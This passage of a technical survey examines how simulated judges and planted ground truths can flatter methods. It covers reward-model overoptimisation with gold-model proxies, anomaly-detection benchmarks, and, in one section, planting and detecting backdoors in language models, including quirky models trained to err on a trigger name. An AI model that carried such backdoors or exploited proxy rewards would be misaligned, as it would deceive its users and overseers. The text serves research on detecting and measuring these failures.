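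Simulating preferences with a language model instead of a formula can still flatter the methods being tested. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that tests with simulated participants correctly predicted that methods for inferring preferences would beat a baseline. But the simulated participants exaggerated their preferences, which made those preferences easier to infer than real people's.

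Some researchers now simulate preferences more carefully. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites Knox and colleagues' 2022 results as a reason not to simulate choices between segments using partial return, and compares whole episodes instead. If two episodes start in the same state, run to the end and involve no randomness, partial return and regret predict the same choice, so the simulation doesn't depend on which of the two models is right.

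Regret may not be the right model either, because it assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two, which assumes only that people understand where the behaviour they are watching will lead. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adds a segment's rewards to the person's own estimate of what will follow. Under this model, someone in the grid example who mistakenly thinks the goal is in the other direction would choose the path away from the goal about 98% of the time, compared with 2% under the regret model.

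*ResponseRank* (2025) tests a learner that uses how quickly people answer as a clue to how strongly they prefer an option. Several models of human choice are plausible, and results on any one of them are hard to generalise, so the paper simulates preferences with two different models. One competing method assumes nearly the same link between preference strength and response time as one of these models, so testing on the other also shows how that method performs without the match.

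## A reward model standing in for human judgement

Researchers often use a trained reward model in place of people to study overoptimisation in language models. As a language model is trained to score higher on a reward model, the true quality of its answers first rises and then falls, even though the score keeps going up.

The same thing happens when people are the judges. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, optimised several policies against it to different degrees, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

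### The gold model and its proxies

Measuring the whole curve takes a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model:

1. Take a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier project that trained language models on human preferences. Treat its score as the true quality of an answer.
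2. Have a language model write pairs of answers to the same prompts.
3. Let the gold model label 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer with the higher score as better.
4. Train smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. They range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
5. Optimise a policy against one proxy.
6. Score the policy's answers with the gold model.

Step 5 used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold scores:

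R_bon(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon d) for best-of-n

R_RL(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL log d) for reinforcement learning

R is the average gold score, scaled so that the starting policy averages 0 and the scores have a standard deviation of 1. α sets how quickly R rises with d, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Each method has its own α and β, which can depend on the proxy's size and training data.

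Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1 for best-of-n. The slope of the curve is 1 − 0.2d, so quality peaks at d = 5, where the KL divergence is 25 and R is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. At d = 10 the gain is back to zero. These numbers are only illustrative, because best-of-n rarely gets that far. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching 25 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose their curve using at most 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

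Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with a third of the gold score's variance, each extra point of proxy score would still add 0.75 points of gold score on average. Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

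### What the gold model shares with the proxies

This setup became the usual place to test remedies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier work on the problem relies on synthetic settings. The judge and the methods under test have three things in common:

- **The kind of network.** The gold model and the proxies are both language models with an extra output for the score.
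- **Consistency.** The gold model always gives the same answer the same score, and it never changes.
- **One number per answer.** The gold model prefers whichever answer has the higher score, and the proxies assume that preferences work this way.

Any of these could make a remedy look better than it would with real people. Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models correlate with one another.

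### Ensembles in the gold-model setup

One remedy is an ensemble, a group of proxies that score each answer together. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on identical data. The five differed only in the random starting values of their scoring layer and the order in which they saw the data. The researchers tried three ways of combining the scores:

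- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises answers on which the proxies disagree

They also made the judge less perfect by flipping 25% of its labels, since human annotators often disagree about that much.

With proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final result of best-of-n over a single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Best-of-n showed no overoptimisation when the researchers used the ensemble's lowest score or penalised disagreement among its members, but it did overoptimise when they used the plain mean with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy eliminated it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered its performance.

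The perfectly consistent judge made ensembles look less useful than the noisy one did, so it did not flatter them in this respect. But people's mistakes, unlike random flips, may well push the proxies in a particular direction.

### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can only correct errors that its members don't share. If each member's score is the true quality of an answer plus a shared error s and an independent error, averaging five members cuts the variance of the independent errors to a fifth but doesn't change s. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove s either, and neither does penalizing disagreement, because s shifts every member's score equally.

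In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found errors of this kind in ensembles trained on human preferences. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then finetuned each one five times on the preference data. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model, like those of Coste and colleagues.

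On a summarisation task, the largest ensembles with separate pretraining beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. In reinforcement learning, overoptimisation occurred in many cases with shared pretraining, but only at the smallest size with separate pretraining.

Some errors remained even when the reward models in an ensemble were pretrained separately. In the data for a chat assistant, about 8% of answers were in list format, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, the policy used lists in about half of its answers. Summaries doubled in length when optimised against an ensemble trained to judge their quality, and those optimised for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. All the members of each ensemble rewarded these habits, so combining their scores did not help.

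A gold model can hide such errors if it shares them. If it favours lists as much as the proxies do, the test counts a needless list as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real risk. Their main judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When they switched to PaLM-2, a language model that had not seen those data, they found that more of the policies got worse with further optimisation. The judge and the proxies are even more closely linked in the gold-model setup, because the proxies are trained on the judge's own labels.

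The first similarity therefore probably makes ensembles look better than they are, though the evidence is indirect. PaLM-2 is only a stand-in for human judgement, and the two studies of ensembles differed in much more than their source of labels. Coste and colleagues also built their proxies from a different family of language models than their gold model, whereas Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 for everything.

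Some later ensembles may be more prone to shared errors because their members share pretraining by design. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that use fewer computing resources, in which the members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers or in small add-ons.

### Comparing simulated judges with people

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, ran the comparison that most of this work lacks. They trained and evaluated policies using three kinds of judge: crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators made from different models and prompts. During training, they also flipped 25% of the pool's labels. To measure variability, they checked how often one judgement from a source differed from the majority of three others:

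| Judge | Variability | Did further optimisation eventually make the policy worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | yes |
| Simulated pool with flipped labels | 0.43 | yes |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | no |

The single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). But when it was used to compare training methods, it rated best-of-n with 1,024 answers much higher than reinforcement learning, which strongly contradicted the results from people. A judge can therefore match people well on individual pairs and still hide overoptimisation.

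Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation even though their gold model was always consistent, perhaps because they used smaller proxies than Dubois and colleagues and generated many more answers per prompt. Still, a consistent judge probably makes overoptimisation look milder than it is, which could make a weak remedy seem sufficient.

The noisy pool was a good guide to which methods work best. Its ranking of methods and existing models correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking, or 0.94 for only the methods that Dubois and colleagues trained. But its labels were a poor substitute for human labels in training. Crowdworkers preferred the answers of a policy trained on the pool's labels to those of a reference model 43% of the time, compared with 44% before that training and 55% for a policy trained on human labels.

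### Consulting the judge again

Developers often collect new preferences as the policy changes, so that the proxy learns about the answers the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit from their curve. If α and β stay the same and training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, the final gold score is

R = d(α_RL − β_RL log d + β_RL log k).

The gain from using k rounds is therefore β_RL d log k. It grows more slowly with each round, because log k is 0.69 for two rounds, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four.

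Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested up to four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and a new proxy learned from the labels. Overoptimisation shrank with each round but had not disappeared after four, and for most methods the improvements levelled off after three.

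The best version trained each proxy on the labels from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original state every time. Part of its advantage probably came from having 4,000 comparisons by the last round instead of 1,000. Training on only the newest 1,000 also did much better than a single round, so fresh data helped too. Averaging the proxies from all rounds was no better than using the latest one when the proxies were small, but it was much more competitive when they were larger.

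Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from where the previous one ended. When Wolf and colleagues trained policies this way, a policy that overoptimised early could not recover, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

A fixed judge is especially likely to make this remedy look better than it is. Repeated training works only if the judge still recognises good answers after the policy has learned to exploit the proxy. The gold model always does, because the benchmark defines good answers by its score, but people can fail to. Gao and colleagues mention labellers who choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and a policy trained over several rounds could learn to produce such answers.

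### Preferences that no score can express

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle, which a gold model that gives each answer one number cannot reproduce. For example, if one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The partial-return and regret models also reduce each option to one number, so they have the same limitation.

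This similarity favours every remedy that produces a single score, including ensembles and repeated training, because it guarantees that a correct score exists. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the similarity. The closest evidence comes from Dubois and colleagues, who found that overoptimisation was strongest when they combined several simulated annotators with random flips, though flips alone also seemed to cause it. Disagreement between annotators may add to the problem, but Dubois and colleagues didn't test whether it makes remedies fail.

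### Larger judges and new scaling laws in 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. K should therefore grow only as fast as log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by just 40%.

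The gold model has 70 billion parameters and comes from the Llama family, while the proxies are Qwen3 models, so a shared family can't explain the results. The √log M curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, including in tests where noise changed about a third of the labels. A plain log M curve fit almost as well for the smallest proxy. The researchers used gold scores to find the peak for each proxy, whereas a developer would need human judgements to know when to stop. They leave a test with human preferences to future work.

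*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives a clearer example of how the choice of judge can affect a ranking. It compares reward models that pick the better of two stories, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The reasoning models agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories, but the gold model rated the policies trained with the immediate ones higher in seven of eight comparisons.

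The gold model was a Qwen3 model that answered immediately, and so were the reward models that won. Raychev and colleagues suggest that shared preferences could explain part of the result, though they have not tested this. When they asked a different judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained with the immediate reward model 42 times, which is close to chance. That judge was also a Qwen3 model that answered immediately, and no human raters took part.

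### Does making the gold model larger solve the problem?

Defenders of the setup point out that the gold model is much larger than the proxy. Coste and colleagues say this size difference simulates how human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly argues that a small proxy imitating a large gold model resembles a large proxy imitating an even more complex human judge.

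The size gap varies a good deal between studies:

| Study | Gold model (parameters) | Proxies (parameters) | Gold model's size relative to the largest proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6 billion | 3 million to 3 billion | 2 times |
| Coste and colleagues | 7 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion | about 5 times |
| Wolf and colleagues | 7 billion | 70 million to 160 million | about 44 times |
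| Aouad and colleagues | 70 billion | 0.6 billion to 4 billion | about 18 times |
| Raychev and colleagues | 32 billion | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | about 2 times |

The size gap between the proxy and the gold model avoids an exact inverse crime. A proxy that could copy the gold model perfectly would never overoptimise, and these proxies do. But the gap only ensures that the proxy makes errors, not that they are the errors it would make in predicting human judgements. The setup may also exaggerate the benefit of larger proxies, because they are closer in size to the gold model. Larger reward models predict human choices better, but in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* doubling their size raised accuracy by only about 1.8%.

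Using a larger gold model also doesn't show how far its scores differ from people's judgements, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agrees with human preferences on 75.2% of validation pairs, and Raychev and colleagues' gold model agrees with Reddit users' votes on 79%. Some of the disagreement is probably noise in people's choices, but Raychev and colleagues' model gave high ratings to a policy that began 94% of its stories with the same line.

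## Anomaly detectors tested on injected anomalies and planted backdoors

In anomaly detection, researchers can check whether methods rank the same on planted answers as on real ones, which is rarely possible in interpretability. Some tabular datasets have labelled anomalies, such as fraudulent payments or network attacks. Researchers can test detectors on these, then replace them with anomalies of their own and test again.

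### Four ways to inject an anomaly

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, compared 30 detectors on 57 datasets. Fourteen of the detectors were unsupervised, meaning that they receive no labels. For the tests with injected anomalies, the researchers took 47 of the datasets and discarded the original anomalies, because nobody knew what types they were. They then fitted statistical models to the normal rows and used them to generate new normal rows and four types of anomaly:

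| Type | How to generate it | Detectors it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Local | fit a mixture of Gaussian clusters, then replace each cluster's covariance matrix Σ with 5Σ | those that compare a point's density with its neighbours' density |
| Global | draw each column uniformly between 1.1 × its minimum and 1.1 × its maximum | those that measure the distance to nearby points |
| Dependency | keep each column's own distribution but make the columns independent | those that use relationships between columns |
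| Clustered | fit the same kind of mixture, then replace each cluster's mean μ with 5μ | those that measure the distance from the bulk of the data |

The dependency recipe uses a copula, a function c that describes how columns depend on one another. If f_i is the density of column i and F_i its cumulative distribution, the density of a whole row is

f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₁(x₁) × … × f_d(x_d) × c(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d)).

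Setting c to 1 produces rows in which every value is ordinary but the combination may be unusual. If the original columns were nearly independent, these "anomalies" are almost indistinguishable from normal rows.

The other recipes also vary in difficulty across datasets. Suppose the normal rows form a single Gaussian cluster and a detector is given the cluster's exact distribution. The chance that this detector ranks a random local anomaly above a random normal row is 73% with one column, 83% with two and 99% with ten. The factor of 5 stays the same, but each extra column adds another value that may be unusually far from the mean. The clustered recipe's effect depends on where zero lies. It would move a cluster of temperatures averaging 20°C to 100°C, but if the same temperatures were recorded in kelvins, it would move their average from 293 to 1,465.

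*Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection* (Mai, Davies and Griffin, 2023) reuses the recipes with different numbers. It gives a factor of 2 for local and clustered anomalies and 0.01 for global anomalies. Taken literally, a factor of 0.01 would confine the global anomalies to a tiny region around zero, though the researchers may have meant a range 1% wider than the data. Two papers can therefore use the same name for quite different anomalies.

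### The winners on each type

In *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement*, Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on 46 datasets with 13 existing unsupervised detectors and their own, MSDE. The scores below are average AUCs, where AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal row.

| Detector | Local | Global | Dependency | Clustered |
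|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.936 | 0.916 | 0.879 | 0.447 |
| KNN | 0.912 | 0.999 | 0.895 | 0.835 |
| PCA | 0.864 | 0.993 | 0.626 | 0.979 |
| HBOS | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.600 | 0.970 |
| Isolation forest | 0.885 | 0.997 | 0.782 | 0.969 |
| MSDE | 0.904 | 0.998 | 0.834 | 0.952 |

LOF (local outlier factor) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It had the best score on local anomalies and the worst on clustered ones, where it did slightly worse than guessing. An anomaly in a tight cluster has other anomalies as neighbours, so its density looks normal by comparison. KNN, which scores a point by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, came first on global and dependency anomalies. PCA, which finds the main directions in which the data vary, came first on clustered anomalies. HBOS builds a separate histogram for each column, so it can hardly detect dependency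 anomalies.

LOF's win on local anomalies is unsurprising, since the paper that introduced LOF also defined local anomalies. But DAGMM, which combines a neural network with a Gaussian mixture, had the lowest score of all 14 detectors on them, even though a Gaussian mixture also generated these anomalies.

MSDE repeatedly moves each point towards denser regions and flags the points that move furthest. It didn't come first on any of the four anomaly types, but it had the highest equally weighted average across them, at 0.922 compared with 0.910 for KNN. Without clustered anomalies, KNN would lead by 0.935 to 0.912. Kar and colleagues' significance test found no reliable difference in AUC between MSDE and KNN (p = 0.32).

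Han and colleagues conclude that knowing the type of anomaly can matter more than having some labels. On the original anomalies, most semi-supervised detectors beat the best unsupervised one after seeing labels for 1% of the anomalies. On injected local anomalies, only one detector that used labels caught up with LOF, and that detector needed labels for more than half of the anomalies. LOF uses no labels but is designed to find local anomalies. The conclusion is reasonable if all the anomalies are of one known type, which is true of injected anomalies by construction but much harder to know about real ones.

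### Making the synthetic data realistic

ADBench's recipes extend the approach in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020). Earlier synthetic benchmarks often used very simple normal data, such as a single Gaussian cluster, and scattered anomalies uniformly around it. Steinbuss and Böhm proposed fitting a model to the normal rows of a real dataset and changing that model in one specific way to produce anomalies. The normal rows would be realistic, and researchers would know exactly what was unusual about the anomalies.

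To test whether the synthetic normal rows were realistic, they trained a classifier to separate normal rows from anomalies, first with real normal rows and then with synthetic ones, and evaluated both versions on real data. When the synthetic rows came from a Gaussian mixture, the classifier typically did almost as well as with the real ones.

Because the generator is known, they could also compute three oracle baselines. If r is a row's density under the model of normal data, o its density under the model of anomalies and ξ the share of anomalies, the scores are:

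- **Regular density**, r, for an oracle that knows only what normal data look like.
- **Overall density**, ξo + (1 − ξ)r, for an oracle that knows the distribution of all the data together but not which part is normal.
- **Classification**, ξo / ((1 − ξ)r), for an oracle that knows both distributions.

The classification oracle did best, followed by regular density and then overall density. The overall-density oracle is the fairest standard for an unsupervised detector, which also receives normal rows and anomalies mixed together.

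Steinbuss and Böhm then tested four detectors, two of them at two settings each, on 19 real datasets and on synthetic data based on them. The detectors ranked in a similar order on uniformly scattered synthetic anomalies and on real ones. LOF with five neighbours came last on the uniformly scattered anomalies but first on local and dependency anomalies. On dependency anomalies, isolation forest and the 100-neighbour versions of LOF and KNN did hardly better than guessing.

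The resemblance is a little surprising, because a uniform distribution fit the real anomalies poorly. Uniform anomalies can apparently produce a realistic ranking of detectors without looking like real anomalies. They were also too easy to detect, since every detector scored higher on them than on the real ones.

Steinbuss and Böhm acknowledge that their generators could favour detectors that use the same statistical models, and suggest leaving those detectors out of the comparison. Doing so would prevent something close to an inverse crime, but it would not remove the looser match between LOF and local anomalies, which share a definition but not a statistical model.

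### Rankings on real anomalies

Han and colleagues found no unsupervised detector that was statistically better than the rest on the original anomalies in their 57 datasets. Clear winners appeared only when all the injected anomalies were of one type.

Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, tested 32 detectors on 52 datasets without injecting any anomalies. Versions of KNN and isolation forest led with average AUCs of about 0.77, while LOF averaged 0.63 and ranked near the bottom.

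The datasets fell into two groups according to which detectors did well on them. LOF and similar detectors were among the best on 12 datasets, which the researchers called "local". On the rest, which they called "global", LOF averaged 0.60 and the best detector, a variant of isolation forest, averaged 0.82. Someone who chose LOF because it did well on injected local anomalies would have chosen badly for about three-quarters of all the datasets.

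The grouping is partly circular, because a dataset counts as local when local detectors do well on it. But two datasets came from an earlier study that selected anomalies to be either local or global, and both were in the expected group. The large share of global datasets may also explain why Steinbuss and Böhm's uniform anomalies gave a realistic ranking.

Mai and colleagues found a similar pattern with self-supervised learning, in which a neural network learns to represent data by solving a made-up task, such as working out how the columns were shuffled. They trained networks on 26 datasets and ran detectors on the representations. On injected local and clustered anomalies, detectors did better with representations from contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same row, than with the raw data. No self-supervised method improved on the raw data for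 injected global anomalies or for the datasets' own anomalies. A paper that tested only injected local and clustered anomalies could have presented contrastive learning as an improvement, even though KNN on the original columns was better at detecting the real anomalies.

Mai and colleagues also point out that real anomalies tend to mix several types. In one dataset of letters, for example, KNN's scores on the original anomalies correlated with its scores on dependency anomalies (0.94), local anomalies (0.84) and global anomalies (0.49).

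### Real benchmarks involve choices too

Many benchmarks described as real also have answers that a designer chose. The designer often takes a classification dataset, declares one class normal, and keeps only a few examples of the others as anomalies. Bouman and colleagues found two datasets where no detector scored above 0.6 but some scored below 0.4, so those detectors would have done better with the labels reversed. They swapped the labels in both datasets, where the designers had treated the larger class as normal although it was more varied.

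How researchers prepare the data also affects the scores. One widely used dataset contains 2,211 web attacks, but only 72 of them are distinct, so an attack's nearest neighbours are often identical attacks at a distance of zero. In ADBench, KNN scored 0.034 on this dataset, which means it ranked almost every attack as more normal than almost every ordinary connection. Isolation forest scored 0.9996. Mai and colleagues trained five detectors, including KNN, on normal connections only, so that attacks could no longer have other attacks as neighbours. All five scored at least 0.87.

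LOF shows a similar reversal on a dataset of 284,807 credit card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. It scored 0.949 in ADBench, which used a sample of 10,000 rows, but 0.511 when Kar and colleagues used the full dataset. The sample would contain about 17 frauds. LOF usually compares each point with a few dozen neighbours at most, so in the full dataset a fraud could easily have only other frauds as neighbours, which would make it look normal. Neither paper tests this explanation, but Han and colleagues found that duplicating anomalies up to six times lowered the AUC of unsupervised detectors by a median of 16%.

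Newer tests often use embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network produces for an image or text. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection*, ranked 12 detectors on 148 embedding datasets built from ADBench's images and texts. Their own method, which scores an item by how much removing it would reduce the dataset's diversity, had the best average rank, 2.35. A nearest-neighbour detector averaged 4.05, and isolation forest, one of the leaders in Bouman and colleagues' tests, averaged 9.20. Results also depended on the network used. On the same collection of photographs, LOF scored 0.70 with embeddings from one network and 0.52 with those from another.

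### Time series that one line of code can solve

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a server's traffic every minute. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress* (2021), Wu and Keogh used single lines of code as a baseline, such as one that flags every point where the value jumps by more than some threshold. These solved about 86% of the series in a popular, mostly synthetic benchmark from Yahoo, which shows that most of the anomalies were too obvious to demonstrate the value of a complicated detector. Wu and Keogh tuned the settings to individual series, so the result doesn't show that one fixed rule would work in practice.

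They also found wrong labels and series with unrealistically many anomalies. Anomalies tended to come near the end of a series, which would reward a detector that just flags the last points. Their replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, contains 250 series with one anomaly each, which the detector must locate.

Point adjustment, a common scoring rule, made results look even better. Anomalies in a time series often last for many points, and an operator may need only one alarm to notice a problem. Under point adjustment, a detector that flags any point in an anomalous stretch gets credit for the whole stretch. False alarms still count one point at a time.

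To see how generous this is, suppose a series has 100,000 points, of which 5,000 are anomalous, and a detector flags 1% of all points at random. If a stretch is L points long, the chance of hitting it at least once is

1 − 0.99^L.

The detector raises about 950 false alarms however long the stretches are. Using these average counts gives the following F1 scores:

| Length of each anomalous stretch | Chance of hitting it | F1 without adjustment | F1 with adjustment |
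|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10% | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 100 points | 63% | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| 500 points | 99% | 0.02 | 0.91 |

Kim, Choi and colleagues showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2022) that this happens on real benchmarks, where random scores could match or beat published detectors. They proposed giving credit for a whole stretch only if the detector flags at least K% of it. With K set to 20, the random detector in the example would almost never get credit for a 500-point stretch.

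In 2024, Liu and Paparrizos published TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 series selected to avoid the known flaws. It scores detectors with a measure that tolerates small timing errors without rewarding random alarms. Simple statistical methods often did better on it than elaborate neural networks.

### Backdoors and quirky language models

Researchers also plant anomalies in the behaviour of neural networks by giving them backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Attackers could hide a backdoor in a model they release to the public. Defenders face two tasks: deciding whether a model has a backdoor, and noticing when an input has triggered one.

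Benchmarks for backdoor detection contain clean models and models in which the designers have planted a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how intensively they trained models to plant the backdoor. Detectors that did well on standard benchmarks became much less reliable when this training was more or less intensive than usual. High scores on the standard benchmarks may therefore partly depend on the backdoors having been planted in the conventional way, much as the success of auditing tools depends on how researchers trained the model organism.

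Mechanistic anomaly detection addresses the second task. It tries to flag inputs on which a model produces its output in an unusual way, even if the output looks fine. A simple version records the model's activations on trusted inputs and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It then gives a new input with activations a the score

(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where the activations vary little on trusted inputs. A detector like this would have caught most anomalies of both kinds in the two-sensor example. But it can miss a change in the model's reasoning that keeps the activations within their usual range, and it can flag a harmless input just because the topic is new.

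Mallen and colleagues created a test for anomaly detectors in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They finetuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. They know which answers follow Bob's rule, so they can check whether a detector trained on Alice's prompts flags Bob's. In their experiments, a mechanistic anomaly detector did this with an AUC well above 0.9.

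The detector may have scored that high just by picking up the change of name. Bob's prompts differ from Alice's in the name as well as in how the model answers, and the name alone changes the activations. A useful control would add prompts with other names that the model answers correctly. If the detector flagged those just as often, it would be detecting unfamiliar names rather than faulty answers.

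Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested a wider range of detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), combining many kinds of internal measurement with many scoring rules. Some detectors separated the two kinds of prompt very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think the approach may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses will probably need both better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

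## How to build ground truths that expose a method's failures

Designers of a planted benchmark can plant the answer in ways that give a method a real chance to fail. That chance tends to disappear when the generator satisfies the method's assumptions, the method receives the true settings, the construction leaves a trace in the data, or the score rewards matching the planted answer.

### Four ways a plant can flatter a method

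When the generator satisfies a method's assumptions, the method can in principle fit the data perfectly. For example, a sparse autoencoder's decoder can in principle reconstruct activations built from directions without error. A benchmark should therefore also include generators that break those assumptions. If each added generator breaks only one assumption, a drop in performance also points to its cause.

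Many methods need settings that users don't know in practice, such as the number of features in a model or the share of anomalies in a dataset. Korznikov and colleagues took their settings from the planted values. A fairer test chooses settings by a fixed rule that doesn't use the planted values, gives every method the same tuning effort, and also reports results for wrong settings.

Constructing a benchmark can leave a trace that reveals the planted answer, such as variances that rise from cause to effect. A designer can check for a trace by writing a baseline that uses only that trace, as sortnregress does with variance. This only works for traces someone has thought of, so it also helps to plant the same answer in several ways. Szablewski and colleagues did this with seven training methods at matched behavioural strength, and they advise benchmark designers not to draw strong conclusions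 from any single model's result.

A method can sometimes score well without finding what the data or network really contain. For example, an explainer can earn points by highlighting a planted motif that the network ignores. Designers can check for this by measuring how high the score goes when there is nothing to find. Szablewski and colleagues used a logit lens score that depends on words related to the planted behaviour, some of which turn up by chance. They therefore also scored each organism for behaviours it didn't have, and used the results as a noise floor. Designers should also avoid scoring a method only with the operation that planted the answer. If they plant a circuit by swapping activations, they should also score it in another way.

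### A useless method that looked good

Even a designer who avoids these problems makes many smaller decisions, and Pawel and colleagues showed how far these can shift a result. They invented a method called AINET (adaptive importance elastic net), which predicts yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a patient will develop a disease. It is a variant of the elastic net, an established form of regression that shrinks the predictors' coefficients towards zero. AINET shrinks a coefficient less if its predictor has high importance in a random forest, another prediction method. The researchers had no reason to expect this to improve predictions on the data they planned to simulate, although the idea sounds sensible.

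They registered a protocol with 128 scenarios, which varied four things:

- the sample size, from 100 to 5,000
- the frequency of the outcome, from 1% to 10%
- the correlation between predictors, from 0 to 0.95
- the number of people with the outcome per predictor, from 0.5 to 20

The main measure was the Brier score, the average of (y − p)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The protocol also called for an oracle baseline, the Brier score of the true probabilities. Subtracting this baseline from a method's score leaves only the error a better method could have avoided.

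The researchers calculated how many repetitions they needed. In a small pilot run, the squared error of a single prediction had a variance of at most about 0.2. Each repetition had 10,000 test cases, and they wanted the average Brier score to have a standard error of 0.0001, so each scenario needed

0.2 / (10,000 × 0.0001²) = 2,000 repetitions.

AINET performed almost exactly like the ordinary elastic net and no better than logistic regression, the simplest competitor. The researchers then made three changes:

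1. They altered the generator so that only a few predictors mattered and one effect was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression when there were few people with the outcome per predictor.
2. They dropped the ordinary elastic net from the comparison, because AINET still hardly improved on it.
3. They reported only the scenarios with few people with the outcome per predictor.

AINET now looked like an improvement on established methods, and the researchers had a plausible excuse for each change. They could say that the remaining competitors covered a good range of complexity, that journals want concise papers, and that AINET was meant for data with many predictors. Readers who saw only the final version could not have known about the changes.

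Pawel and colleagues recommend registering the protocol because comparing it with the final paper would reveal all three changes. They acknowledge that researchers could still run simulations until they like the result and register the design afterwards. Registration also doesn't help if the planned generator favours the new method from the start.

Other safeguards limit what researchers know. Researchers can hide the methods' names until they have settled the analysis, or one team can generate the data and another analyse them. Pawel and colleagues also want reviewers to encourage authors to look for conditions in which a new method is expected to do worse than its competitors or break down.

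### A design procedure

These precautions fit into a procedure with six steps:

1. Write down what the method assumes.
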